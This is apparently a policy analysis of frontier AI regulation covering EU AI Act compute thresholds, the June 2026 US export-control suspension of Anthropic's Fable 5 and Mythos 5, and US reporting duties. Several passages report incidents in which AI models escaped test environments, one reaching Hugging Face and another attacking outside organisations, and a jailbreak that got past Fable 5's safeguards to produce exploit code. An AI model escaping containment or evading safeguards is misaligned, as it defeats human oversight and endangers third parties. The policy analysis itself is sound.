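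Anthropic is also trying out a small new rule. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors. Amodei suggests a law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model. Unlike the old promise, this rule does not depend on a finding of danger, so uncertain tests matter less. But Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier.

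## The EU AI Act's compute threshold and enforcement powers

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives developers much less say over when their obligations apply and whether to meet them than commitments they write themselves. When the computation used to train a general-purpose model exceeds a fixed threshold, its developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

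### How a model comes under the stricter rules

Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter rules apply only to models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Companies could argue about that definition for years, so Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, unless its developer shows otherwise.

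Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers usually know this before training starts, because they have to plan a large training run and reserve the computing power. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they should therefore estimate the total compute before they begin, and keep counting if the estimate is below the threshold. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the developer.

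When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that the model does not belong in the class. It bears the burden of proof and should supply evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that the risk is absent. The stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, so the developer gains nothing from delay, as was true under Anthropic's ASL-3 rule.

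The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. The criteria, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the computation used. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

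A successful rebuttal exempts a model that the threshold wrongly caught, and the Commission can use designation to cover a dangerous model that the threshold missed. Rebuttal should work better, because a developer knows its own model and has a strong interest in escaping the rules. Designation is harder because the developer of a dangerous model below the threshold has no duty to notify anyone, and the Commission may not find out about the model in time.

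Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model and the computers it runs on secure. Developers can show that they comply by following an official code of practice, or explain to the Commission why their own methods are adequate. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary duties, but not if they carry systemic risk.

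In a safety framework, test results decide whether the trigger condition holds, whereas under the Act, crossing the compute threshold makes testing compulsory. No article lists which safeguards a given capability requires, so a false trigger is less burdensome under the Act. A company whose harmless model passes 10²⁵ FLOP has to pay for tests and paperwork but does not have to withhold the model.

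### Counting the computation

For a common type of language model, the Guidelines approximate the training computation as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 reflects the work done for each token. The model first predicts what comes next, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the calculation to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

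| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large example | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Smaller example | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would reach it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

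The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Many newer models are divided into parts and use only a few of them for each token, so training takes much less computation. DeepSeek reported that V3, the base for its leading model of January 2025, had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion for each token. Its training therefore took about a third of the computation needed to trigger the presumption.

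Developers may instead count from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is their top speed in FLOP per second and U is the fraction of that speed they achieve on average. Ten thousand chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent of it, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. This method also gives a regulator a way to check what it is told. A company could misstate the number of tokens it used, but it would find it harder to hide ten thousand chips and a month's electricity.

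The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The margin matters only for models near the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model in the table would still be below it if the estimate were 30 per cent too low.

Deciding which computation to count is harder than calculating the total. Developers must generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer uses a model to write 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to write all 100, unless the examples are publicly available. It does not have to count safety tests, failed experiments whose only benefit was what its staff learned, or the training of a separate model used to score the main model's answers.

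### Why the count is only a rough guide to danger

Training compute has practical advantages over a capability threshold as a trigger. It is a single number that a developer knows in advance and that does not need interpretation by experts such as biologists. A model cannot distort it in the way it might distort a test result. It also does not depend on chip prices, unlike the cost threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047.

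The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. Better data or a better algorithm can produce a more capable model with the same amount of compute. Danger also depends on what the developer trains the model to do. According to the Guidelines, a model that can only play chess or forecast the weather is not a general-purpose model, however much compute its training used. By the same reasoning, a specialised model for designing viruses would probably fall outside these rules, although it might be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot.

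Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, further weakens the link between compute and capability. Suppose a company trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens generated by the 400-billion-parameter model in the table. Training the small model takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and generating the text takes about 4 × 10²⁴, at two operations per parameter for each token. The total is less than half the threshold. The 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP spent on the large model do not count, even though much of the small model's capability may come from it. A company might not escape the rules by distilling its own model, because the Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large training run as a single model, but it has a better chance if it distils a competitor's.

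Developers also now use much more computation after the initial training, giving a model difficult problems and reinforcing the methods that succeed. The Commission counts this computation toward the total, but the simple formula leaves it out if D covers only the initial training text. A developer relying on the formula could therefore pass the threshold without noticing.

Computation at run time does not count toward the threshold. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and can solve harder problems if they have longer to do it. For the 70-billion-parameter model, writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, some 450 million times less than its training. Its users could let it reason a thousand times longer, and perhaps make it far more capable at some tasks, without adding to the compute that the law counts.

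Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, and it is not obvious whether the Commission should raise or lower it. If the efficiency of algorithms tripled every year, the rate in Anthropic's example, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The Commission also has a reason to raise it, because the law is meant for the most advanced models and, as developers use more computation, many models above 10²⁵ FLOP will no longer be among them.

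The conflict comes from the definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with other models rather than with a fixed level of danger. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, releasing a better model does not make the first one safer. The Commission says it will consider changes in risk as well as in capabilities, which leaves it room to keep such a model in the class. Still, the developer of an older model could reasonably argue from the text that the state of the art has moved on.

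### From duties to enforcement

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply. During the first year the Commission could classify models and discuss problems with their developers. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission promised to assume that companies that had signed the code of practice but not yet carried out all of it were acting in good faith.

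A year without penalties gave companies time to adapt and gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, time to prepare. But it also meant that developers had duties the Commission could not yet enforce with fines in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

Since August 2026 the Commission has had a series of increasingly severe powers. It can demand information, and if that is not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model. It can do this through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can use outside experts. Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to add safeguards, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3 per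 cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A fine of three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days' sales. A developer in a close race might accept a fine of that size to gain a month's lead, so the power to take a model off the EU market is probably the stronger deterrent. Article 93 also seems to make withdrawal easier to order than safeguards. The Commission can order safeguards only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on restriction and withdrawal contains no such condition. Both measures must still be "necessary and appropriate", and a court would presumably expect good evidence before it let the Commission ban a major product.

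Under Article 93, if a developer offers safeguards during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can also make the offer legally binding and close the case. The developer could then no longer withdraw the commitment on its own, the way Anthropic withdrew its voluntary promise to pause.

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the questions also covered outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission still gets most of its information from the developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders which complained that the strictest duties depend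 on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' compute figures and test results.

That capacity is part of the premium on the Commission's powers, and critics in Brussels doubt that the EU is investing enough in it. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) recorded complaints about the pace of enforcement and the resources devoted to it. The scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to a designation or an evaluation, met in person for the first time on 23 November, at only its second regular session (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

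### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The first serious use of these powers may concern incidents in developers' own testing. These include OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and an incident, disclosed by Anthropic, in which a Claude model reached the internet and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November it was asking how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

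On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could begin that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If an investigation of OpenAI opens in December, it will start about five months after the company disclosed its breach, which is quick for a competition case but slow for AI. The Commission would still have to gather evidence and hear the company before it imposed anything.

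Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for those purposes. On this reading, an unreleased model that escapes from a test is not yet legally a general-purpose model, so Article 55 did not require its developer to prevent the escape. Legislators had a sensible reason for the exemption, since university laboratories should be able to try out ideas without a compliance department.

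The Commission can fairly reply that parts of the Act and the Guidelines would make little sense if the stricter rules began only on the day of release. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Under the Guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at its first large training run, risk assessment should continue from then on, and the incidents that developers must report include serious cyberattacks and a model's copying of its own weights. The duty to notify can also arise before training. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

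But the Guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one. The court would have to reconcile a duty and an exemption that both cover development. It could do this by holding that the exemption protects models that never reach the market, and that a developer that releases a model must have managed its risks from the beginning. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, that supports both the duty and the exemption. Under the recital, models used solely for research before release are outside the definition, but the exemption does not remove the obligation to comply once a model "is placed on the market".

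Whether the exemption applies also depends on the facts of each incident. It is of little help to a company whose model was already on sale in Europe when it escaped from a test. It also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", although a test that reaches the real world by accident may not count as such testing. The Commission considers a model to be on the market, even if customers are never offered it, when its internal use is essential to a product or service for others. This might include a model that writes the code for a commercial one.

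Virkkunen maintains that the existing law can deal with systems that escape human control, as Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) reports. If the courts disagree, the Act will be weakest inside companies, where developers keep their most capable models before release. Even after a model crossed the compute threshold and its developer notified the Commission, the Commission could not act until the model launched.

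### How legislators postponed the high-risk rules

The powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but another large part of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems, did not. These rules cover systems such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for credit, and were due to apply in two stages, in August 2026 and August 2027. They are meant to work with technical standards that spell out what a company must do, but the bodies writing the standards fell behind. The European Commission proposed amending the law, explaining that consultations during 2025 had revealed "implementation challenges".

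Under the proposal of November 2025, the high-risk rules would apply to uses such as recruitment six months after the Commission decided that standards and other guidance were available, and to AI built into regulated products twelve months after that decision. If the guidance never arrived, the rules would still apply from 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. The amended Act requires certain organisations to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. This duty now starts on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the Commission is collecting comments on the assessment form until 15 January 2027.

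There is a fair case for such a delay, because companies cannot easily comply with a rule before anyone has settled what compliance means, and early enforcement would have punished some firms for guessing wrongly. Option theory also often recommends waiting for better information. But the information in this case was about how prepared companies and officials were, not how much harm the systems were doing. A trigger based on readiness also gives influence to whoever controls the preparations. Companies help to write European standards, and those that expect to lose from a rule have little reason to hurry. The fixed final dates limited that problem, although legislators could move them again.

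The opening worked example illustrates the cost of this uncertainty. Regulating now had an expected cost of 24, assuming the rules started in time. Let s be the probability that legislators postpone the rules until after the danger appears, making them as late as slow legislation would be. If companies eventually pay for compliance either way, the expected cost becomes 24 + 20s. If s is 0.2, the expected cost is 28, the same as waiting for the danger to appear before starting to write a law.

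## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government took two of the world's most capable models offline within hours, whereas the EU took two years to bring its enforcement powers over AI models into effect. The US used the Export Control Reform Act, a 2018 law controlling exports of sensitive technology. The act does not specify how capable or dangerous an AI model must be before officials should apply it.

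### Eighteen days offline

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to show such a model to the government up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners with officials. An abandoned draft from May had set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing.

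A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (Reuters, carried in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

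The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

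On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff, but Fable 5 stayed offline. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

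### The law behind the letter

Companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to export certain goods and technologies. The department usually identifies these in public rules, which take time to write. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. These letters take effect without public consultation, and Commerce has sent them fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, because it covered foreigners everywhere.

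The order could reach foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with this rule and with both provisions Lutnick cited.

| Legal rule | What it allows | Difficulty |
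|---|---|---|
| 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 | A licence requirement for exports that may serve military intelligence in listed countries, such as China and Russia | The order covered nationals of every country, and the letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible |
| 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) | Interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security | Members of Congress asked whether Commerce had skipped the consultation that the statute requires |
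| 15 C.F.R. § 734.13(b) | Treating the release of technology or source code to a foreigner in the US as an export | Users of a hosted model never receive its code or weights |

The last and most serious difficulty concerns what the government was trying to control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three possible targets: the model's weights, its answers, or any use of the model.

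The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the company's servers when a customer sends a question, so a rule about weights would affect only employees who can access them. Some of those employees might be needed to fix the flaw.

A model's answers might also count as technology, since the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, including tools for cyberattacks. However, the letter did not mention particular answers. It required a licence for the models as a whole, although most questions people ask them have nothing to do with cyberattacks.

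Export law has not traditionally covered use of the model. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and in 2016 it wrote that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a hosted model through distillation without seeing its weights. Anthropic itself has complained about such copying. *Harvard Law Review* compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. A skilled programmer can do this with much effort, yet the deemed-export rule expressly exempts that version. Distillation also takes a great many queries, so it is a better reason to restrict suspiciously heavy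 users than to forbid a single question.

Other laws fit no better. Sanctions law already covers some cloud services, but it bars controls on "informational materials", which might include what a model writes. Commerce could have put the models on its public list of controlled items. The Biden administration had made a rule listing model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The government had given up the power that fit best, though even that power would probably not have reached ordinary users.

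No court has decided the question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose drafting software for lawyers depends on Anthropic's models, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion argued that ground lost to competitors during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact". A week later the government lifted the controls and Legion dropped the suit, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records. The firm criticizes the order, but it represented Legion and so has an interest in the matter.

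An essay in Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately block any attempt to require permits for AI models without a plausible basis in statute. But Commerce cited a statute, and even a weak legal claim can be enough to support a short order. A company that complies on Friday evening and gets its product back within three weeks has little reason to spend years suing its regulator.

### Two accounts of the flaw

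Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagree about how much this mattered.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's view. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks wrote that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports a similar account from the administration, which accused Anthropic of failing to respond seriously. Lutnick's letter instead cited the risk that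 military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models. The two reasons are compatible, since a model with faulty safeguards would be useful to a spy agency, but Lutnick offered no evidence for either.

On the evening of the order, Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the software flaws as minor and already known. When Anthropic later tested other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws. All eight models it tried could produce the demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If these tests are right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in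 an open letter.

However, Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. The tests also covered less than officials had to consider. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. Someone who learns of an unexpected flaw in the safeguards may reasonably worry about others, even if the first attacker gained nothing valuable by exploiting it.

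Anthropic responds that it had deliberately set its filters to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, so a minor jailbreak can get past them without reaching anything dangerous. It says Amazon found a jailbreak of this kind. Anthropic's testers and the government's had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". The center is part of the department that issued the order, so its agreement is good evidence for Anthropic's case, although the report of it comes from Anthropic.

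On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this flaw. The government may have had more evidence that it kept secret, but four members of Congress from both parties could not tell from public accounts whether it did. In their letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they ask, among other things, what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same capability, and how long Anthropic had to respond before the order. According to the person close to the company, officials first contacted Anthropic on the day they sent the order, in which case any refusal would have come within hours.

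Whether or not the danger was real, the order led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also interrupts more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the fix still inconveniences users even though the suspension has ended.

### The suspicion of retaliation

Anthropic was already fighting the government in court when the order came. Early in 2026 it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which cut it off from defence work. Anthropic sued, arguing that the Pentagon had violated its rights to free speech and due process, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Taps Trump-Targeted Law Firm to Fight Blacklisting*. In August a federal judge struck down the designation as unconstitutional.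 A second designation, under a different statute, was still before an appeals court in early September, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

Several facts could suggest that a grudge motivated the June order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move" to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic very little time and, by the company's account, nothing in writing about the flaw.

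Several facts suggest that the order was not an attempt to ruin Anthropic. The warning came from Amazon, which would lose money if Anthropic did badly. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concern with the White House. Officials then met Anthropic's technical staff almost daily and lifted the controls after 18 days. They also restricted OpenAI's next model, though less strictly. Even the Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the administration, accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

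Some people held Anthropic partly responsible because it had long warned of such dangers. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed mandatory outside testing and a government power to block or revoke the release of models that pose catastrophic risks. Treating this proposal as consent to the order would be unfair, because he had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which the order did not provide.

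The August ruling concerned the Pentagon, not the Commerce Department, so it supports the suspicion but doesn't prove it. Officials may have been sincerely alarmed and also less patient with a company they disliked. *Axios* reported that personality differences added to the clash. Lutnick addressed the June letters easing and lifting the controls to Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, instead of Amodei. In September Lutnick said of the company: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." This could mean that Anthropic had fixed a security problem or that it had learned to be agreeable. If Commerce had published a standard in advance, outsiders could have checked whether it treated Anthropic as it would have treated any other company.

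### From one order to permission in practice

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It had planned a general release but, at the government's request, gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and that the company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration gave what *Axios* called a green light for a broad launch.

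No law required OpenAI to wait those twelve days. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the order against Anthropic served as an implicit threat, because every developer now knew what could happen to a company that refused a request. On this view, the government had to use its power only once, and the power continued to influence companies after it went dormant again. Companies that receive only a request also have no formal order to challenge in court.

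The argument is persuasive but hard to test. OpenAI had already been discussing its plans with the government and might have agreed to a short delay without a threat. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, describes officials choosing which organisations could use new models, a decision that companies had previously made. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not give approvals for releases. Only a company's refusal of a government request would show whether approval is required in practice.

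Executive Order 14409 does not settle the matter either. Its disclaimer only bars reading the section on frontier models as authority for a licensing scheme, and the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The letter of 12 June relied on export law, so it did not strictly contradict the order. Anthropic also could not have sued based on the disclaimer, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

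The government can also press companies through its purchases. An essay in Lawfare argues that procurement can turn a voluntary framework into a condition of doing business with the government, without a licensing rule. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 confirmed its author's prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary programme would work as compulsory pre-approval.

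The order gave agencies until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was ready but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for it to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the large companies had read the rules while open-source developers had mostly been left out. The framework was still unpublished by mid-October, and Conner could not establish which models it covered or whether developers could still share their models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

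The government has a sensible reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, the time limits or the names of the officials who decide. A developer can work out from the EU's published rules, before training begins, whether its model will exceed the compute threshold, but in the United States it must ask the National Security Agency.

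The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that important developers may decline to take part because the review is voluntary, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets, so who will pay for the work is unclear. The government may therefore be controlling releases without having paid the option premium, which here means funding people who can judge those releases.

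### Speed without a standard of proof

In June 2026 officials were very willing to use a dormant power, although the worked example at the start assumed that their willingness would be the weak point. Export law let them act on a Friday evening without a vote, a hearing or a published finding. Being able to act this quickly is an advantage because a dangerous flaw in a widely used model could do a great deal of harm over a weekend.

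A low standard of proof is reasonable at first because officials need to act quickly. Suppose that each day of a suspension does 1 unit of harm to society, and each day a dangerous flaw stays open does 10. If officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a flaw is dangerous, leaving the model online does 2 units of expected harm a day, so they should suspend it even though the flaw is probably harmless. If three days of tests then show that ordinary models can do the same thing, and the probability falls to 5 per cent, the expected harm of leaving the model online falls to 0.5 units a day and the suspension should end. The first three days prevented a net 3 units of expected harm. If the suspension continues to the eighteenth day, the other fifteen days add a net 7.5 units.

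These figures are invented. If the danger had instead stayed at 20 per cent until the new classifier was ready, all 18 days would have been worthwhile. Nobody outside the government can tell which version is closer to the truth, because Lutnick published no conditions for starting or ending the suspension. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that the letter of 30 June also contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing system, because under an ordinary one a company at least knows what it must do to qualify.

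Much of the harm fell on customers and allies, whom nobody had consulted. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while testing them, which interrupted some of the safety work that might have shown whether the order was necessary. Some European legislators called the American power a "kill switch" and a reason to build their own systems. One week before the letter, Trump had signed a memorandum stating that no company should be able to switch off an AI system that American forces depend on. Allied governments have the same interest in keeping the systems they depend on. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such unpredictability makes international cooperation on AI risks harder.

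An undefined trigger may also discourage people from reporting flaws. If one jailbreak report can take a company's main product off the market, its partners may hesitate to investigate, and the company may prefer not to invite outside testers. Anthropic nevertheless opened a programme for researchers to submit new jailbreaks, but a company with less money or a worse relationship with the government might be less forthcoming.

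Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun to draft a scale that could provide part of the missing standard. It scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. The scale would be more useful if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

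It would still cover only the evidence, not who decides or how long a restriction lasts. Winter and Bullock left emergency powers off their list for fear of abuse, but the June order shows that a government can improvise one from an older law. The Center for American Progress therefore wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. Bills to define such a power are already before Congress. With a limit of a few days, renewable only by showing evidence to a judge, Lutnick could still have acted that Friday evening. To keep the order in force past the middle of the following week, the department would have had to explain to a judge why Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models still on sale.

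## Reporting duties and proposed emergency powers in the United States

Congress has not passed a law designed to stop a dangerous AI model, so the Commerce Department had to adapt export law to do so in June 2026. Most of the AI rules American legislators have enacted concern information, requiring developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to a government office. Several bills in Congress would add an emergency power.

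### From a federal rule to state laws

President Biden created the first reporting duty in October 2023, when he used the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. President Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, and the department never finished the rule. Dropping the rule saved the industry little, since the department had estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds. But it left Commerce without compulsory reports to draw on when it had to decide about Anthropic's models seventeen months later.

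California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of damage above $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

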